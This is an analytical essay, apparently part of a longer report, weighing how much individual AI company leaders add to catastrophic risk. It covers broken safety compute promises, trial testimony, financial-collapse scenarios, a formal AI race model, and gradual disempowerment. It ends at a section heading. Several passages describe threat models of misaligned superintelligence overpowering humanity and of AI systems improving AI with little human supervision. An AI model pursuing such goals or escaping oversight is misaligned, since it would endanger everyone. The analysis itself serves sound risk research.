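The size of the gap depends on what OpenAI promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. A share of 1 to 2 percent is 10 to 20 times smaller than 20 percent, but only 2.5 to 5 times smaller than 5 percent. The promise also covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller part of the total as the company bought more. The most forgiving interpretation, that nearly everything would come in the final year, can't be tested because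 OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year.

Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products." Altman and Brockman thanked him publicly and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They put more emphasis than the team had on rigorously testing models in development. After the New Yorker article, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" said that the company still had an alignment team and that it was one of OpenAI's largest and best-supplied research programmes. If so, the broken promise is still good evidence about how far to rely on OpenAI's promises, but not about its safety spending in 2026.

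Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety but that he still treated it as a priority. He also said that running an AI company requires heightened integrity. Days after publication, someone threw a petrol bomb at his house, and he wrote a blog post calling the article "incendiary." In the same post, he described himself as conflict-averse, admitted handling the 2023 board badly and apologised to people he had hurt (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*). Farrow told the German newspaper taz that Altman later apologised for his choice of word (taz's *Investigativjournalist über Sam Altman*).

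### Testimony under oath

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk accused them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman. The legal question was about a charity's purposes, but the lawyers spent much of their time on whether Altman tells the truth.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to safety. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no." This comes closer than anything in the private papers to showing how a leader's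 lack of candour could put an unsafe model into use, although it concerns only one model, which nobody has linked to a disaster.

Former directors gave similar evidence. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying," but said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed (CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the board had been extremely concerned about not receiving proper notice of ChatGPT's launch (Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*).

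Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He blamed the trouble with the board partly on "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive it, KEYT reports.

Several of Altman's critics are also his competitors. Musk runs an AI company, and Amodei, Murati and Sutskever all went on to run one. But commercial rivalry can't easily explain the complaints those three made before they became competitors. Amodei wrote his notes and Sutskever his memos while they still worked at OpenAI, and according to Fortune (2025), Murati was already telling staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI.

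The nine advisory jurors agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their finding and dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*). The jurors had deliberated for less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*). Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether Altman had been dishonest.

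### The same question for Amodei

The dispute over judgement extended to Amodei in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She linked the idea to Amodei's remarks. In February he told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people. The article also included his view that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions, and a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

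Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his full statement. He argued that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, however efficient it might be, and said that Axios had confused AI that runs society with AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. The Straits Times points out that he did not address his previous remarks, although he did defend his remark that democracies might someday need fully autonomous weapons. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Axios stood by its reporting.

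Most of the remarks at issue concern particular tasks, so they are weak evidence that Amodei wants AI to govern. But handing over tasks can also be dangerous, especially the task of building the next AI system. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he has not said how much supervision is enough. That decision directly affects the risk of losing control of AI, and a mistake about it could matter more than anything he has said in an interview.

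Statements by Amodei's rivals don't show better judgement than his. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea," and Amodei says almost exactly the same thing. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

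### Musk, Zuckerberg and Hassabis

At the trial, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Farrow, who has also investigated Musk, told taz that there are many safety questions about Musk's own model, Grok. In the best-known incident, in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." Musk said that it had been too compliant with users' prompts and that xAI was dealing with the problem. The episode suggests poor testing before release, but a chatbot that posts vile messages is far less dangerous than one that can kill millions of people.

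Brockman made a different criticism in court. He said that Musk knew rockets and electric cars but not AI, and that the founders had doubted he would spend the time to learn. Musk said he had supplied the money, connections and vision. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make correct decisions that were not obvious to others. Brockman and Altman were defendants in Musk's lawsuit, so what the three men said about each other needs equal caution.

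The concern about Zuckerberg is that Meta publishes models, and once strangers have copies, no company can recall them or repair their safeguards. His argument that AI should be widely held is a reasonable reply to the fear of a dictator. It is a weaker reply to the fear that one person will use a model to make a pathogen, because wide access would include that person.

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, so none of them can claim to be unaware of the danger. The most detailed evidence about any leader's conduct comes from the New Yorker documents and the trial testimony, which concern OpenAI. Altman may look worse than Hassabis or Zuckerberg partly because outsiders know more about him.

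### The argument from consent

Some people object to these decisions whatever the leader's record. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström writes that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

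By Häggström's calculation, even a one in a million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he is wary of relying on sums that multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. He also discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest acceptable chance of extinction from AI a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent. Aaronson thinks the gamble is worth it because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving n releases would be

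0.98ⁿ

which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth.

Individual consent is hard to apply to a technology that affects everyone. In medicine each patient can refuse, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, hardly any technology could go ahead. If they can't, some people will bear a risk they never accepted. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition has been met. Amodei partly agrees, having written that no single decision-maker should settle how far to automate.

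The complaint about consent is separate from the claim that a particular leader adds to the risk. Even the most careful taxi driver would need the passengers' consent to jump the bridge, so replacing a reckless driver with a careful one would not resolve the complaint. Similarly, a chief executive who made the world safer than any likely successor would still be imposing a risk on people who had no say. Voters could also approve a leader who then made catastrophe more likely.

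### Whether a successor would have chosen differently

Evidence that a leader behaved badly doesn't show that the next person would have behaved better. For example, Murati briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI in November 2023. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to her about the missing computing power, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Kahn's sources say she took part in decisions to refuse the team's requests. She did not respond to Kahn's questions.

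The gap between 20 percent and 1 or 2 percent therefore measures a broken promise, and it may greatly overstate Altman's personal effect. His effect is the difference between what he gave the team and what Murati or another likely successor would have given it, which could be close to zero. Amodei's statement supports this possibility, since he says that rival companies' products do not differ materially in how far they automate tasks. But he also says that no other AI company matched his refusal on autonomous weapons.

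Some evidence suggests that individuals affected OpenAI's safety budget. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the superalignment team with enough influence to get it chips, and five of them said the shortage grew worse after he stopped working there in late 2023. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If the five are right, a company led by Sutskever might have spent more on safety, but he was much less likely to be chosen as leader than someone acceptable to investors.

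Candour is more likely to depend on who leads the company. Competition can push any chief executive to launch early or spend less on safety, but it doesn't require anyone to tell a colleague that the lawyers have approved something when they haven't. A successor could keep the same budget and release dates and still tell the board the truth.

Invented numbers show how much that might be worth. Suppose OpenAI has a 30 percent chance of being the decisive company, and that the risk of catastrophe in that case is 20 percent under a leader who misleads the board. An honest successor makes the same plans, but the better-informed board stops one in ten of the decisions that would have ended in catastrophe, which lowers the risk to 18 percent. With no effect on rivals, the first leader adds

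0.3 × (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points, about one chance in 167. The whole of that difference depends on a board that can act on what it learns. If the directors know the truth but cannot make a decision stick, the honest successor is exactly as dangerous as the dishonest leader.

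## The view that a leader's failure is the danger

People who fear an AI leader's failure have different events in mind. A company could run out of money and cause other businesses to fail. A careful company could fall behind less careful ones. Or AI could earn far less than investors spent on it, which would hurt the economy but might make extinction less likely.

### Altman and the global economy

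In October 2025 Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told investors that Altman could "crash the global economy for a decade" or take everyone to the promised land, and that nobody yet knew which. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Now Has the Power to “Crash the Global Economy”* cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI had made over $1 trillion in financial commitments while taking in about $13 billion a year. Most of these commitments were promises to buy chips and computing power over several years rather than debt, so a default would mainly hurt suppliers counting on OpenAI's orders.

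Some of those suppliers also had investment ties to OpenAI. The Economist's *Much of AI boom depends on one company* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI while selling it chips worth about the same amount. AMD, another chipmaker, expected to sell OpenAI about $90 billion of chips by 2030 in a deal that might give OpenAI a stake in AMD. Oracle, which runs data centres, had a $300 billion contract. These arrangements amplify good news, because each order raises the supplier's share price and makes the next order easier to finance. If OpenAI collapsed, a supplier like Nvidia would lose both a customer and an investment.

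Scott Galloway, a professor and technology analyst, thought a collapse at OpenAI was the most likely trigger for a market crash. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Scott Galloway warns of 'nowhere to hide' in markets*, reports that Galloway credited AI with 80 percent of stock market returns since the launch of ChatGPT and noted that ten companies made up 40 percent of the S&P 500. If he's right, the market is fragile because so much of it depends on one technology, and something other than OpenAI could also set off the crash.

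In a Wall Street Journal column quoted in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI Becoming 'Too Big to Fail'?*, Tim Higgins compared the worry about OpenAI to the one about the banks and carmakers that the US government rescued in 2008 and 2009. A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels obliged to save it. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that she later walked the comment back.

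The comparison with banks is only partly right. When a large bank fails, other businesses can't pay their staff the next morning, but if OpenAI failed, most of its customers could switch to Claude or Google's Gemini fairly quickly. The two are similar in that lenders who expect a rescue will lend more, so even the hope of a rescue lets a chief executive take a bigger risk.

### What The Economist found when it imagined OpenAI bankrupt

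The Economist tested the fear in October 2025 by working out what each group connected to OpenAI would lose if the company went bust. OpenAI's 149 investors would lose the $35 billion they had put in, but most would survive, and 45 of them also owned part of Anthropic. The 4,500 employees would lose their stock options but easily find other jobs. Oracle would suffer badly. AMD might lose sales, though its shareholders would no longer have to give OpenAI a stake.

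The leader's failure might hardly affect other chipmakers, because chips were in short supply and other companies were waiting to buy them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the chips that Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD design. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, its fixed assets grew by 30 percent while the combined quarterly sales of those three customers more than tripled.

The Economist also looked at share prices. After four of OpenAI's six big deals that year, 49 large AI companies, together with Intel, Samsung and SoftBank, gained a net $1.7 trillion in value, even though some of them lost a total of $435 billion. When Oracle gained $250 billion, for example, Alphabet and Meta lost a combined $40 billion. A setback for OpenAI may therefore help its competitors, and The Economist concluded that "key-firm risk looks manageable."

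The share prices are weaker evidence for this conclusion than the chip shortage. A net gain of $1.7 trillion after losses of $435 billion means that the winners gained about $2.1 trillion, or roughly $5 for every dollar the losers lost. If a bankruptcy reversed those movements, most of the sector would fall. But even the shortage would protect chipmakers only while other companies still wanted the chips. So Galloway and The Economist disagree mostly about whether investors would see the bankruptcy as one company's mismanagement or as a verdict on AI.

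### Larger sums in late 2026

The amounts at stake have grown a lot since then. Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion by June 2026. That is over five times the figure in The Economist's exercise. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* reports that OpenAI expects to burn through $85 billion in 2028, even if its sales double that year. In June OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Musk's SpaceX listed at a value of about $1.8 trillion.

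Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, listed on 19 November and reached a value of about $2 trillion that day. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Microsoft and TSMC were among the suppliers and competitors that bought $26 billion of its shares privately. Amazon already owned nearly 15 percent of the company and Google about 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*), so Elon Musk's company would lose one of its biggest customers if Anthropic failed.

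The economy now depends less on Altman alone than it did when Rasgon wrote. But the companies share suppliers and investors, so they are more likely to fail together, and with stock market listings the public would bear more of the losses. Investors were already nervous in November. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes hit seven-month lows on a day when Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned, though he soon returned.

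Officials have worried about the sector as a whole. Tariffs, government debt and warnings of a bubble in technology stocks were among the main concerns of finance ministers and central bankers before the October 2025 meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, according to Bloomberg's *World Economy Under Triple Risk of Tariffs, AI Bubble and Debt* (2025).

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives some idea of how much of the danger comes from Altman himself. In November 2025 he was planning to spend about $1.4 trillion, over 100 times OpenAI's annual revenue. Anthropic's commitments are about 11 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion. Even at the monthly revenue of $2 billion that OpenAI reported in March 2026, its ratio would be nearly 60. Any leader of a frontier company would probably have signed enormous contracts, since Amodei did, but Altman seems to have bet much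 more heavily on growth that hadn't happened yet. Replacing him now would not undo the bet, because his successor would inherit the contracts.

### Key people in securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors what could go wrong. They often list key-person risk, the harm that losing one individual would do to an organisation or those who depend on it. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX calls Musk the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success" and discloses that it has no key-person insurance on him. SpaceX also warns that his other companies divert his attention.

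Anthropic tells investors it might not be able to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts Amodei's reputation among the most striking risks in the filing.

Such disclosures are about harm to shareholders, which can differ completely from harm to humanity. If a company is more reckless than its rivals, losing a leader who is brilliant at raising money could ruin its investors but make everyone else safer.

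### From a crash to a catastrophe

A recession is far less severe than a catastrophe that kills many millions of people or brings down major institutions. After the financial crisis of 2008, American unemployment reached 10 percent and several famous banks disappeared, but governments, courts and payment systems kept working. In the dot-com crash, which is a closer comparison, the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value, but the recession of 2001 was mild, partly because investors had bought most of those shares without borrowing. AI companies and their suppliers are now borrowing more, which makes a repeat of 2008 easier to imagine.

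The worst precedent is the Depression of the 1930s, which helped bring the Nazis to power before a war that killed tens of millions. It was only one cause of that war, and Britain and the United States remained democracies through mass unemployment. Still, a severe depression could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a leader makes a company's collapse 10 percentage points more likely than a successor would, one collapse in five causes a global depression, and one depression in 20 ends in catastrophe. Then the leader adds

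0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a leader could do great economic damage while contributing far less to catastrophic risk than one who releases a dangerous model. Extinction is more remote still, because a depression would have to lead to something else that could kill everyone.

Financial trouble could also make AI more dangerous. Safety research brings in little money, and OpenAI's managers reportedly refused chips to their safety team even while the company was growing fast. Anthropic warns that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because most of its revenue comes from usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes reporting that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $252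 billion regardless of how much computing power it uses. Any savings would have to come from other spending, such as staff and outside testing.

But if customers left, Anthropic would have idle chips it had already paid for. A leader could give these chips to safety researchers or use them to train a model that might win the customers back. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, against its shareholders' financial interests. That gives its directors some legal protection if they make the safer choice, but doesn't require them to. Anthropic is also in no immediate financial danger. thezvi calculates that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing.

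Financial failure seems most likely to lead to catastrophe by making a company desperate. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the owners of a nearly bankrupt company have little more to lose if it releases an untested model and a lot to gain if the model sells. Insurance probably wouldn't restrain them. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

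A distress sale would also carry some risk. Creditors want the highest price, and the highest bidder for a powerful model may not be the most careful. A trained model is easy to copy, so thieves might also steal it from a company that had just dismissed its security staff. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so if it failed, the owners of those machines would look for new customers and might charge them less. The US government could block a sale to a hostile country, though, and the most likely buyers would be large American companies that already have their own models.

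The effect on governments is hard to predict. An indebted government in a recession might avoid rules that could put people out of work, and one that had bought part of OpenAI to save it would be regulating its own investment. After the 2008 financial crisis, however, Congress passed much stricter rules for banks.

A crash could also slow AI development, which Amodei has asked for. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if the industry spent the time making AI safe. A crash might provide that time but take away the money for safety research. Even so, several years of lower spending on chips might well reduce existential risk overall, particularly if governments or charities kept paying safety researchers.

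### A careful company that falls behind

Anthropic's founders think powerful AI is coming whether they build it or not, and that the world is safer if a careful company is among those at the front. Only a company with very capable models can study their dangers directly, and rivals and governments are more likely to listen to a large one. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry. The founders wrote in a letter to investors that they had started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers." If this reasoning is right, a commercial failure at Anthropic would be bad for everyone.

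Critics reply that a careful company in the lead speeds up the race. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 warned that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives," according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

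The industry's history partly supports the critics. OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI, so worry about the existing companies has twice produced another competitor. The Los Angeles Times attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI to its coding assistant, Claude Code. In 2026 OpenAI dropped or delayed several other projects and concentrated on its own coding tool. It might have done so anyway, but Anthropic's success appears to have pushed OpenAI toward the kind of AI most useful for speeding up AI research.

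Both arguments can be put into numbers. Suppose a careful company has a 30 percent chance of being the decisive one, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if it is and 20 percent if a rival is. The total risk is

0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.185

If the company falls behind and its chance of being decisive drops to 10 percent, the total becomes

0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.195

Its failure has added one percentage point. But if its rivals then felt less pressure and everyone took more time, each company's risk might fall by a point:

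0.1 × 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.185

The harm has disappeared. With these invented figures, even a very small effect on the speed of the race cancels the benefit of having a careful company near the front. Supporters of Anthropic's strategy therefore need to show that the company is much safer than its rivals, that the rivals would race just as hard without it, or that they copy its precautions. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

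It is also uncertain how much safer Anthropic would be under pressure. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training of stronger models to better safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees often described the policy to one critic as binding the company to a mast, but the promise to pause was only implicit, and a clause let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with looser, qualitative ones. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

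On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei pledged that it would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He said the new money strengthened its resolve. But thezvi reads the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI. A careful company that was losing would have a strong reason to rush that step, which Amodei himself says needs meaningful human supervision.

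A company can fall behind briefly without lasting harm. Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, in thezvi's judgement, and then regained the lead with a new model. The argument also applies to leaders other than Amodei. Anyone who thinks Hassabis is the most careful of the five leaders should worry about Google DeepMind falling behind, although Google's other profits make DeepMind much less likely to run out of money.

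### If the technology disappoints

The Economist made an exception to its reassuring conclusion. If OpenAI failed because AI proved less transformative than promised, its rivals would also be in trouble, and nobody would buy the spare chips. This would do much more economic damage than a bankruptcy caused by Altman's mistakes, but he would be less to blame, since a better manager could not have made the technology work.

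Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has argued that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Yet Mint reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 1,500 in 2025 to more than 11,900 by the end of September 2026. This growth makes a sudden loss of interest less likely than it was when The Economist wrote, though it doesn't prove that customers are making a profit from AI.

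If AI stopped improving, the existential risk would fall sharply, because both loss of control and an AI-enabled coup require systems more capable than today's. A commercial disappointment would reduce the risk less. Competition could push prices so low that no company recovered its costs, even while the models kept improving and becoming more dangerous. Existing models would also remain after the companies that made them failed, including models that outsiders have downloaded and can use for cyberattacks.

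## The view that competition and institutions are the danger, whoever leads

People who hold the structural view expect anyone who runs a frontier AI company to take roughly the same risks, because they would face the same rivals, investors and governments. They think safety works like a price war, which could leave all the companies poorer and which no chief executive could end alone. If they are right, a leader and the most likely successor are about equally dangerous, however large the total risk is.

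### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is using AI to do harm, for example by faking a politician's voice. An accident is a system doing something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), argues that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, like explaining an avalanche by what set it off without asking why the slope was so steep. Both imply that a better-intentioned user or a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, because the danger comes from the incentives around everyone involved.

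One of their examples is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. States that mostly wanted to defend themselves therefore had to act before they knew what their neighbours intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Similarly, if AI helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

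Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Other engineers in the same jobs would have felt the same pressure, which supports the structural view. But part of that pressure came from one executive, and a boss who had made clear that safety came first might have prevented the death.

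### A race between identical teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument about competition into a mathematical model. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

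Score = c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If two teams are equally capable, the less careful one wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. µ determines how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety, so a team gains little by skimping when µ is large.

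Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

(ε / µ) × s × e = ε / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

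If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both took every precaution, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But either team could then gain by being slightly less careful than the other.

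The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For two teams with µ = 1, the formulas give:

| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up. If every team knows where the others stand, the strongest team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. AI companies publish test scores for most of their AI systems, so they know a good deal about one another.

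Adding teams usually increases the danger. When five teams are at full enmity and none knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Merging would reduce the pressure to race, but it would also remove the competitors who might stop one leader from seizing power.

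In these formulas, the risk depends on the number of teams, their enmity, how much ability matters and what the teams know. The formulas include no term for a leader's character, and every team follows the same rule.

### When the winner makes no difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the danger would exist even without a race. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

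Their argument begins with how AI systems get their goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its goals down, so those goals may match their intentions only in the situations they trained it on. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. A superintelligence with similarly accidental goals would need energy and materials, and people would be in its way. It would be able to defeat them, and it would not have to hate them to do so. Engineers could not learn from the failure, because nobody would survive it.

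In the race model, a company without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety and takes every precaution. Yudkowsky and Soares think even these precautions would fail. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether the winner is careful or reckless. They want an international ban because, without one, the most optimistic company could go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

But it matters who wins unless disaster is nearly certain. If the risk is 99 percent under every leader, one leader's care can change almost nothing. If it is 5 to 10 percent, the range of medians in surveys of AI researchers, one leader could easily be twice as dangerous as another. The argument's weakest step is probably the claim that training will produce goals different enough from human ones to be fatal, which researchers still dispute. And even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a chief executive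 could reduce the risk by refusing to build superintelligence or helping to get it banned.

### Losing power without anyone deciding it

A catastrophe might also happen without a winner or a decisive event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems can't run without people. Companies pay workers because they need them, which gives workers money to spend on what they want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the civil service. Even a harmful ideology has to leave enough people alive to spread it.

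AI could end this dependence without anyone planning to seize power. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that lets faster, cheaper AI make decisions. A country that relies on human officers and officials may fear falling behind a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist these pressures to eventually lose out to those who give in. They cite states that live on oil revenue as a precedent, because such states depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to respond to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

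In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but lose their influence, because more and more of the economy supports the activities of AI systems. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI to pay everyone an income, could backfire, because people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

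The coup argument also relies on AI replacing people who could refuse to cooperate. But unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone who wants power. It can happen just because companies and governments want to keep up with their competitors.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals are using networks of household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has weakened democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would destroy civilisation alone, but each makes the others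 harder to deal with.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Replacing Altman or Zuckerberg would probably do little to prevent it, because thousands of companies and government agencies would still have their own reasons to adopt AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because AI companies need electricity, chips and investors, and a world of failing power grids and mass unemployment might not be able to provide them. It is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because the economy keeps growing in their scenario. But a slow process would give voters and governments time to react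 while they still had power, so the outcome depends on how quickly people notice and whether they can agree on a response.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

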